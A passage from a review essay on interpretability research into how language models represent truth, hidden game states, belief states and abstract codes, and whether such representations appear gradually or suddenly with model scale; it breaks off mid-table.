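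*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports poor transfer between tasks. Across seven datasets, the truth directions were largely perpendicular, and training on a mixture of tasks didn't fix the problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on simple statements work on logical variations of them and on answers to questions. According to Poulis and colleagues, the probes transferred well to the variations but less well to the questions.

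These results don't rule out an effect of size, because Poulis and colleagues didn't test any model above 9 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model might have a direction that also covers counting. But the results do mean that the common direction in the largest Llama-2 is evidence only of a representation of truth that is general across simple statements.

### Noticing that the rules have changed

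A model can learn about grammar and truth from its training text. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, looked for a general code for something a model has to work out from the prompt.

The experiment used a reversal-learning task adapted from research on the human brain. The model sees a made-up word, such as "baf" or "teq", and has to choose "left" or "right". A correct choice earns $5 or $25 and a wrong one earns nothing. Each session has four words. The correct choice for each word stays the same for 15 to 32 trials, and then all four reverse without warning.

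After the first surprise, a model that represents which of the two sets of rules is in force can reverse all of its choices at once, while a model that has only memorized the correct choice for each word has to relearn the other three. Zeng and Wang therefore looked at the first time a different word appeared after the surprise. They counted a session as showing inference if the model got significantly more of these trials right than expected by chance. With 12 reversals, for example, it would need at least 10 correct choices.

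Among 11 Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models showed inference in more of their sessions. The share of sessions with inference had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

The researchers then looked for a code for the current rules that was the same for every word. They used two measures:

- **Cross-condition generalization** is the accuracy of a probe that learns to tell the two sets of rules apart using some of the words and is then tested on others.
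- **Parallelism** is the cosine between the shifts in the activations of different words when the rules change. It is 1 if every word shifts in the same direction.

Sessions with inference scored higher on both cross-condition generalization (0.85, compared with 0.75 in the other sessions) and parallelism (0.50, compared with 0.41). The models represented the word's identity almost perfectly in both kinds of session, so the difference was specific to the rules.

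The effect of size on this geometry is less clear. Probes decoded the current rules significantly better from larger models, but the two measures of generality only trended upward with size. Larger models also produced more of the sessions with inference, so part of the difference between the two kinds of session may come from differences between the models.

Training could make the code more general without adding parameters. After Zeng and Wang trained the models on other sequences from the same task, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 76%, and parallelism rose from 0.48 to 0.64.

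In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to make the shifts more parallel, not to predict the sequences. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%, which suggests that the geometry helps cause the better choices. But they had to group the activations by rules, choice and reward to compute the shifts, so this training may also have taught the models something about the task.

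### Models built to keep concepts apart

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) claims more broadly that larger models separate concepts more cleanly. The company based this claim on its own models, which it trains to be interpretable.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts and added a module just before the model's output. The module splits each activation h into three parts:

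h = k + u + ε

where k contains the labelled concepts, u contains concepts that the model finds for itself, and ε is the remainder. Besides predicting text, the training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and for keeping k and u from storing the same information.

The company trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured four properties. These were how accurately the module detected the labelled concepts, how separate k and u were, how much of each prediction passed through the concepts, and how well the learned concepts matched their labels. It fitted each property m to

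m(P, D) = e ± (A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ)

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the value that m approaches as both grow. The other letters are constants that the fit determines.

This formula separates the effects of parameters and data, which most of the other comparisons can't do. The number of parameters mattered most for detecting concepts and keeping k and u separate, while more data mainly helped the learned concepts match their labels. The formula explained 62% to 94% of the variance, compared with 49% to 75% for a formula based on compute alone.

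Guide Labs also fitted the compute-only formula to its smaller models and used it to forecast four results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Three forecasts were close. For the fourth, the formula predicted worse separation of k and u than the larger model achieved, so it was least reliable for the property that the main claim depends on.

We can conclude little about ordinary language models from these results. Training rewarded the separation directly, so it isn't emergent even in the weak sense, and larger networks usually get better at whatever their training rewards. Separation is also different from generality, because a model could represent k and u completely separately and still have a code for truth that fails on a list of five cities.

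## Do networks represent hidden states that their inputs never show?

Researchers can't easily judge how well a model represents truth or grammar, because nobody knows exactly what an ideal representation would contain. They can avoid this problem by training a network on the outputs of a process they fully understand, such as a board game. They know the true state at every step, but the network receives only the outputs. If a probe can recover the state from the network's activations, the network must have inferred it, unless the probe computed the state itself.

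### A board game without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello from a list of the earlier moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square, and its vectors for the squares started random, so nothing in the input showed that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

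On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games. Memorizing games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of all games.

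Linear probes at first got at least 20% of the squares wrong when classifying them as black, white or empty, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from a record of the moves.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. Errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that no legal game can produce, where the model can't have learned its answers from examples.

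### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each disc. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe can't use a direction that marks "mine" to identify the black discs. When they relabelled the squares as mine, yours or empty, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% with the original labels. This representation also suits the model's task, because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players.

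The directions also worked for interventions. Adding a single vector at each layer to change a disc's owner cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02 errors.

A probe could recover part of the board from a record of who played where, even if the network had not learned how discs change colour. Garg set a baseline for this by working out what each board would look like if no disc ever changed colour. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

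*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the board code appeared even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and became stronger with more layers. The code is therefore emergent in the weak sense but, over this range, not in the strong sense.

The board code also doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that the model has simpler shortcuts for the end of the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board code still changed the predictions at that stage, so the model seems to use both the board code and the shortcuts.

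### One step of belief updating

A complete list of moves determines an Othello board exactly, but for many processes the observations don't determine the state. An observer can at best assign a probability to each possible state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this set of probabilities a belief state.

They used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and outputs the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each, and then outputs a letter. State 1 outputs A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. States 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way.

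The table T(A) gives the joint probability of each move and the output A. Its first entry is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765.

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If η is the row of current beliefs, the new beliefs after an A are

η′ = ηT(A) / (sum of the entries of ηT(A))

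Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 1/3 in each state and sees an A. Multiplying these beliefs by the table gives a third of each column's sum. The columns sum to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, so the three results add up to 1/3. Dividing each result by that total gives new beliefs of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

A second A would raise the belief in state 1 to 0.97. If the second letter were B, the beliefs would be about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The same letters in reverse order would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so an observer can't just count letters.

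### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal belief in all three. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller triangle near the first corner, and B and C do the same for the other two corners.

After any letter, the belief in at least one state is 0.37 or more, so the beliefs leave a hole in the middle of the triangle, except for the starting point. The next letter shrinks and distorts the whole pattern, including the hole, and moves it towards one of the corners. Each further letter makes smaller copies of those copies. The result is a fractal, a shape that contains ever smaller versions of itself.

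Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on ten-letter sequences from this process, then fitted a linear map from its final activations (64 numbers each) to the ideal beliefs. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, including when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the activations, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the map can't produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

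But the model might represent only the probabilities of the next letter. In Mess3, these are almost the same thing as the beliefs. From the table, the probability that the next letter is A works out as

P(A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (belief in state 1)

and the same formula holds for B and C with states 2 and 3. The next-letter probabilities therefore form the same fractal at a smaller size. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that no linear probe can distinguish the two in this process.

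In Shai and colleagues' second process, different beliefs about the hidden state can lead to the same next-bit prediction. The process outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. If an observer knows that a new group of three has just started, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is. But the observer needs to remember the first bit to predict the third, so its belief after seeing a 0 should differ from its belief after seeing a 1.

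The distances between the model's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The model therefore keeps information that is useful only for later predictions. The researchers couldn't recover the full pattern from any single layer and had to combine the activations of all the layers. By the final layer, a model can discard differences that don't affect the next token. The researchers didn't change the activations, so their study doesn't show that the model uses these beliefs.

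### Training for up to 100 million steps

Shai and colleagues saw the Mess3 fractal become clearer over training. Farrugia-Roberts measured this in much more detail, using 16 transformers of about 142,000 parameters that he trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long as theirs. He tracked two errors:

- **Prediction error** is the model's average surprise at the next letter, minus that of an ideal observer who updates beliefs perfectly.
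- **Probe error** is the mean squared difference between the ideal beliefs and those that a linear probe recovers from the final layer.

After a short initial phase, both errors fell together, roughly as power laws. In a power law, each tenfold increase in training divides the error by the same factor. The rate of improvement seemed to change during training, so Farrugia-Roberts claims only that the improvement was smooth and roughly followed a power law.

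He then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. Its probe error kept falling for about the first 30 million, but later rose and began to level off. If the model had been approaching the ideal beliefs, the error should have continued to fall.

His explanation is that the model approaches a slightly different set of beliefs, which a transformer of this size can compute. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. The ideal observer updates its beliefs one letter at a time, and each update depends on the last. Attention instead combines information from all earlier letters in parallel, so it carries out only a constrained version of the calculation.

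Suppose the activations after n steps are γ(n), the point they approach is α, and the point that encodes the ideal beliefs is α + δ. If the squared distance to α shrinks as An⁻ᴱ, where A and E are positive constants, the squared distance to the ideal is

An⁻ᴱ − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term is by far the largest, so the error follows a power law. In the end only the last term remains, and the error levels off. In between, the middle term can push the error below this final level.

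For example, if α is at 0 and the ideal is at 1 on a line, the squared error against the ideal falls from 9,801 to 81 to 0 as the activations move from 100 to 10 to 1. The error then rises to 0.81 and 0.98 as the activations continue to 0.1 and 0.01, even though they are still getting closer to α, the point the model is converging to. A rising probe error can therefore mean that the researcher's target is slightly wrong for the model, rather than that the model's representation is getting worse.

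Farrugia-Roberts came up with this explanation after seeing the error rise, but he predicted in advance that it would level off. Under a simplifying assumption about the path of the activations, the formula didn't fit the measured errors. All of this comes from a single run, and he presents it as an illustration.

The experiment varied only the length of training, so it doesn't show whether a model with more parameters would represent the beliefs more accurately, though he suggests it might. It also shows only that better representations correlate with better predictions. In Mess3, some of that correlation may come from the choice of process, because the ideal beliefs are a linear function of the ideal next-letter probabilities. Repeating the experiment on the process with the three bits would be a stronger test.

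### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also predict well without representing the state correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect 4 played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a model that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

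They proposed two tests that look at longer continuations. In the compression test, two sequences lead to the same state, and a model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the sequences lead to different states, and if a continuation is legal after only one of them, the model should allow it after that one and reject it after the other. They applied these tests to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for routes through Manhattan. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and others from random walks.

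| Training routes | Parameters | Training tokens | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy for location | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 120 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models nearly always chose a legal turn, and a linear probe could usually recover the current intersection. But even the best model failed the compression test half the time. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, many streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much better map, so isolated mistakes can't explain the impossible streets.

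The models trained on shortest routes also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with a random legal turn, the first model completed 69% of its routes. When they replaced one in ten, it completed fewer than 10%. The model trained on random walks still completed 97% when half the turns were random.

The two tests are strict. A pair of routes fails the compression test if even one continuation has a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. The distinction test also requires a model to allow every legal turn, but a model trained on shortest routes should give most detours a low probability. The model trained on random walks is a fairer test case, and its map is much better, though still faulty. It may do better because its routes were more varied or because it had more data.

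The results for Othello-GPT are also mixed. The version trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the version trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately after a detour. So this objection doesn't undermine the board representation that Nanda and colleagues found in the random-game version, but training on Othello games doesn't guarantee a coherent model of the board.

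Vafa and colleagues also tested larger language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. Llama 3's accuracy on fully specified puzzles rose from 85% at 8 billion parameters to 98% at 70 billion, but its compression score rose only from 0.18 to 0.25 and its distinction score from 0.23 to 0.57. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but the results show that a model can give near-perfect answers and still be inconsistent about which arrangements remain possible.

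### What carries over to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model relies on the true state when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of simulated planets, and it reached an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions.

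In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. A model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

Some of this failure may be unavoidable. The transformer was given only positions, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the model could hardly infer that mass, which is one of the two in Newton's law. But the distance was available from the positions, and it was still missing from three of the five formulas. Vafa and colleagues mention a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in, that did recover the law of gravity from orbital data. *From Kepler to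 Newton* (2026) likewise links what transformers learn about orbits to their inductive biases, or built-in tendencies.

The 2025 study also tested models on Othello. The researchers assigned a random 0 or 1 to each board, fine-tuned models on a few examples and checked how they labelled other move sequences. If a model relies on the board, it should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on the game therefore made the model more likely to confuse different boards, especially those with the same legal moves.

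A model can use the board to choose its moves and still rely on something else when it learns a new task, so this result doesn't contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT. Shai and colleagues' results suggest one possible reason. A transformer's final layer can lose differences that don't affect the next token, even when earlier layers contain them, and fine-tuning on a few examples may mostly use what remains in the final layer. The models also differ in how often their top predictions are legal moves. Vafa and colleagues report about 90% for their Othello models, although they also describe this as nearly 100%, while the original Othello-GPT reached 99.99%.

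### States inferred from the prompt

The networks described so far learned about each hidden process during training. A language model may also infer one from its prompt, with its weights fixed. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) placed familiar but unrelated words on a grid and prompted Llama-3.1-8B with a random walk between neighbouring words, without showing it the grid.

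As the walk got longer, the model became much better at choosing a neighbouring word as the next one. Its activations for the words also shifted until a plot of their main directions of variation resembled the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports similar shifts in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. But it argues that models have trouble using these representations for anything else.

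The model may not need a map of the grid to name a word's neighbours. According to *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Arditi traced the improvement to induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came next. Once the walk has passed through a word several times, the model can name one of its neighbours by copying. If the heads also mix information about neighbouring words into each word's activation, neighbours will have similar activations, and a plot of those activations could show a grid that the model never uses as a whole.

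Balcells and colleagues gave six language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them invented for the study. Linear probes recovered the ideal beliefs about the hidden states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. In two of the four families of processes, the next-letter probabilities could not fully explain the probes' accuracy.

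The researchers then replaced the belief part of the activations with a different belief. The models' predictions shifted to match it, especially when the change was in the last third of the layers. Inserting random beliefs didn't have this effect. The shift may come only from the part of each belief that determines the next letter, since the researchers couldn't show that the rest affects later predictions.

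High probe scores are also easier to reach here than they seem. For most of the processes, probes scored surprisingly well even on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the letter before it. The models' predictions were typically about as good as those of an observer who remembers only the last three to five letters.

Gemma-4-E2B, the model with the fewest effective parameters, had the weakest results. On 10 of 20 processes from two families, it predicted no better than an observer who remembers a single letter. But the six models come from three families with different training, and Balcells and colleagues leave the effect of size on these beliefs to future work.

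Such beliefs are harder to look for in ordinary text, because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the features of Gemma-2-9B for groups arranged in triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidates. Only a few of these were shapes in which a text's position helped predict something that no single feature could, and the paper treats these few as preliminary evidence.

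## Does internal structure appear suddenly or gradually with scale?

Most of the changes described so far are gradual. Dates became steadily easier to decode in larger Llama-2 models, planning features gradually became active as Qwen-3 models got larger, and belief states in a tiny transformer sharpened roughly as a power law over millions of training steps. But some researchers report that representations change abruptly at a certain size. Their claims revive an older dispute about whether models' abilities appear suddenly or only seem to.

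### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2022, Wei and colleagues documented "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear at a certain scale instead of improving gradually (Anderson, *The Geometry of Thought*, 2026). In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps may come from the choice of metric. Many of the tests gave credit only for answers that were entirely right.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The table shows five imaginary models, each with half the error rate of the one before.

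| Accuracy per token | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The models improve at a constant rate, but the bottom row seems to show an ability that the smallest one lacks. On a 100-question test, the smallest model would probably get none right. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. Even the model with 0.95 accuracy per token would score 0.08 on 50-token answers.

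Real errors are correlated, since a model that misunderstands a question will probably get most of the answer wrong, and this weakens the effect. A jump in the score can also matter in practice, because a program with one wrong token may be useless. But it isn't good evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

### Cutoffs in internal measures

A probe's R² gives partial credit, so this objection doesn't apply to it directly, but many other internal measures contain a cutoff. Li and Kim's count of successful grammar probes, for example, depended on a five-point margin. A sparse autoencoder that keeps only the strongest feature has an even harsher cutoff. If two features have strengths of 1.00 and 0.98, it sets the second to zero, and a tiny change in the activation can reverse which one it keeps.

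Tests of statistical significance can also create apparent thresholds. If an effect has a size of 0.1 in every model, but the margin of error is 0.15 in small models and 0.05 in large ones, the effect will be statistically detectable only in the large ones. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case. It relates the curvature of a model's representations to how well they predict brain activity, and one part of this relationship is consistently detectable only in larger models such as Pythia-1B, which the paper attributes to a better signal-to-noise ratio.

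The smooth curves for dates don't rule out sudden changes in individual facts. If models learned each of a thousand dates abruptly, but at a different model size for each, the R² over all of them would still rise smoothly.

### Concepts that switch on at 410 million parameters

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report one of the sharpest thresholds. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions through Pythia models and saved the activation at each question's last token. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features, only one of them active per question, on the activations from the 12-billion-parameter model.

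Another language model labelled each feature from ten questions that activated it. It then used the label to try to tell five questions that activated the feature from five that didn't. The researchers kept a feature only if the F1 score on this test was above 0.9, which allows one false alarm and no misses. They matched these features to nine subjects, such as physics and law, by comparing the labels with the subjects' names.

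Sawmya and colleagues looked for the same features in the smaller models by rotating each model's activations to fit the largest model's as closely as possible and feeding them to the same autoencoder. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in the four models with 14 to 160 million parameters, but about 95% were active in the model with 410 million. The researchers take this as a sign that a model needs a certain capacity to store these concepts. They identified the threshold by looking at the curve, and since they tested no size between 160 and 410 million, it could lie anywhere in that range.

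The threshold may instead mark the point at which smaller models begin to resemble the largest one. A smaller model could represent physics well, but along a direction that the rotation doesn't align with the largest model's physics feature. The researchers checked the rotation with two measures of similarity. CKA, which compares the overall pattern of similarities between questions, rose smoothly from just over 0.90 in the smallest model to 0.99 at 6.9 billion parameters. The other measure, which compares the angles between activations, was 0.34 in the smallest model and rose sharply starting at 410 million parameters, the same size at which the concepts appeared.

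A model with 160 million parameters should be able to tell physics questions from law questions by their vocabulary. Even the smaller Pythia-70M has features for plural nouns. Some of the concepts are only loosely tied to their subjects. For example, the three features for history are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions".

Sawmya and colleagues used the same features to follow the 12-billion-parameter model through training. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% were active at the end of training, after 143,000 steps. The share fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. The researchers suggest that the model may have been reorganizing its features, in which case an inactive feature doesn't mean that the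 concept is missing. The model is unlikely to have lost a third of its concepts and then relearned them.

Their comparison of layers also suggests that information can be present even when a feature for it is inactive. Features from the first few layers were mostly inactive in the middle of the network and partly returned at the end. The middle layers must still have carried the information in some form, because later layers can only use what earlier layers pass on. To test whether small models lack these concepts, researchers could train a separate probe for each subject on each model's own activations.

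### Legal reasoning at two sizes

Anderson makes the broader claim that scale reorganizes how models represent reasoning, but only in some subjects. In the study, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote more than 25,000 chains of reasoning about law, science, mathematics and code. The final-layer activations at successive tokens trace a path from h₀ to h_T.

The table gives some of the measurements. The number of components is how many principal components it takes to explain 95% of the variance. Alignment is the average cosine between each path's overall displacement, h_T − h₀, and the average displacement. The clustering score is higher when the paths fall into distinct groups.

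| Subject | Measure | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | components | 501 | 274 |
| Law | alignment | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Science | components | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | components | 501 | 501 |
| Code | clustering | 0.13 | 0.42 |

Anderson calls these changes phase transitions and says that legal reasoning "crystallizes" in the larger model. But we can't tell whether a change is sudden or gradual from only two model sizes, because either kind of change could produce the same two measurements. The models also come from different releases, and each wrote its own text. If the larger model structures its legal answers more uniformly, or ends them with the same few words, its paths will be better aligned even if it reasons in the same way as the smaller one.

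The value of 501 is also suspicious because it appears in two subjects and in both models, although the models' activations have different widths. A limit in the method, such as the number of activations sampled, could explain this. If so, the figures for mathematics don't rule out a change.

Anderson also reports that successive steps along a path tend to point in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4 in every subject and at both sizes, and interprets this as an oscillation built into transformers. But unrelated activations would give an average of −0.5, because the step from h₁ to h₂ adds h₂ and the step from h₂ to h₃ subtracts it. A value of −0.4 may therefore mean little more than that activations vary a lot from one token to the next.

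### A dividing line near a billion parameters

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, preprint, May 2026) covers enough model sizes to look for a threshold. It compares seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and three models from other families.

The unembedding is the final matrix of weights, which turns the residual stream into a score for each token. Xu tested whether the distances between activations depend more on the directions this matrix uses than on random sets of directions of the same size. At each model's best layer, the unembedding's directions scored 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random sets. Models with a width (the number of values in each activation) of 2,048 or more kept this alignment throughout training, but in models with a width of at most 1,024, the late layers gradually lost it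 even while predictions kept improving.

The models therefore divide by width, between Pythia-410M (1,024) and Pythia-1B (2,048). No Pythia model has a width between these two, so the change could be gradual over that range.

The small models don't seem to lose the information, either. Xu traced the change to a few dominant directions that moved away from those the unembedding reads, and removing these dominant directions restored the alignment. Suppose two activations differ by 1 in each of ten directions that the unembedding reads. Their squared distance is 10. If they also come to differ by √90 in one direction it doesn't read, the squared distance rises to 100, and the ten useful directions account for only a tenth of it. The distance then reflects the useful differences poorly, even though they haven't changed.

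Size may not be the only cause of such differences. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that training choices such as batch size affect the effective rank of the unembedding, which is roughly the number of directions it uses substantially. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found the same sequence of three geometric phases during the training of Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion. Its measures show no divide at a billion parameters, but they don't contradict Xu's result because they describe how variation spreads across directions.

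Xu has since replaced the preprint with a different paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), whose main argument doesn't distinguish small models from large ones. It gives a reason to distrust distances in general. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might find "cup" and "glass" about equally likely. Raising one word's score by a small amount ε and lowering the other's by ε changes the prediction, but the same change to two very unlikely words barely affects it, even though the scores move just as far.

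Xu tested this on ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters by changing the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but in every model they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. Measures based on distance, like the earlier one, can therefore miss the differences that matter most for prediction.

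### Size against family and layer

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared the effect of size with those of model family, layer and type of text. They wanted to know whether the tokens of a prompt are arranged like points on a tree, as one might expect of nested phrases or program code. For any four points, one can pair them up in three ways and add the two distances in each pairing. On a tree, the two largest sums, s₃ and s₂, are always equal. The researchers define their score as

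δ = (s₃ − s₂) / (2 × largest distance)

so a perfect tree scores 0.

They took 818,904 measurements from ten models, using prompts about mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval), what pronouns refer to (WinoGrande) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table shows how the final-layer score changed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in two versions of Qwen2.5.

| Prompts | General model | Mathematics model |
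|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | +0.024 | +0.019 |
| HumanEval | +0.021 | +0.093 |
| WinoGrande | −0.022 | +0.039 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.051 | +0.031 |

In the general model, the direction of the change depends on the prompts. Most of these changes are small compared with the differences between models of about the same size. Over all prompts, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0.633 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.429. Specialized training also had a larger effect. On programming prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.676 in its general version and 0.438 in the version trained for coding. The layer mattered most, with scores of about 0.995 in the middle of the general model and 0.549 to 0.676 at the end.

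However, these scores can't come from the formula as printed. With straight-line distances, which are used here, four points can score at most 0.29, the score for the corners of a square. Some definitions leave out the factor of 2, but that only raises the limit to 0.59. Yang, Hu and colleagues must have calculated something else, and it isn't clear whether it measures how tree-like the activations are. If they treated all the models alike, their numbers still show that some geometric property depends more on model family and layer than on size. Both Qwen2.5 sizes are above a billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't test the thresholds that Sawmya and colleagues and Xu reported.

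### How a shared direction forms during training

None of these studies explains why an abstract code forms at all. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains this mathematically for a two-layer linear network. The network's inputs belong to four classes: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles.

Subtracting the average activation for red circles from the average for red squares gives a shape direction for red objects, and the same subtraction for blue objects gives another. The abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between these two directions, so it is 1 if the network represents shape the same way for both colours. It is the same quantity as the parallelism Zeng and Wang measured in language models.

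Each shape direction contains a part a that is the same for both colours and a part e that reverses with colour, so the two directions are proportional to a + e and a − e. If a and e are perpendicular, as the theory assumes, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = ‖e‖² / ‖a‖²

If a is twice as long as e, ν is 1/4 and α is 0.6.

During training, the squared length λ of each part grows at the rate

dλ/dt = kλ / (1 + γλ)²

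where γ is a constant and k is larger the more strongly that part is present in both the inputs and the target outputs. While λ is small, it grows exponentially, so the part with the larger k quickly pulls ahead. Once λ is large, growth slows until λ is proportional to √(kt), which lets the other part catch up somewhat. In the long run, ν therefore approaches the square root of the ratio of the two k's. If νₓ and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and targets themselves, the final score is

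α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Suppose νₓ = 1, so the two shape directions are perpendicular in the inputs, and ν_y = 0.04. The final score α is 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. But if both parts start out equal and very small, with γλ = 0.001, α climbs from 0 to above 0.99 and later falls towards 0.67. The equations contain no threshold, yet the shared direction forms quickly and then partly fades. A researcher who compared two checkpoints could see either a rise or a fall. Yang, Saxe and Latham found a similar pattern in an image network, whose score rose and fell during training and settled well below 1.

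Nonlinear functions weaken the alignment. Suppose two neurons have these values before σ is applied:

| | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
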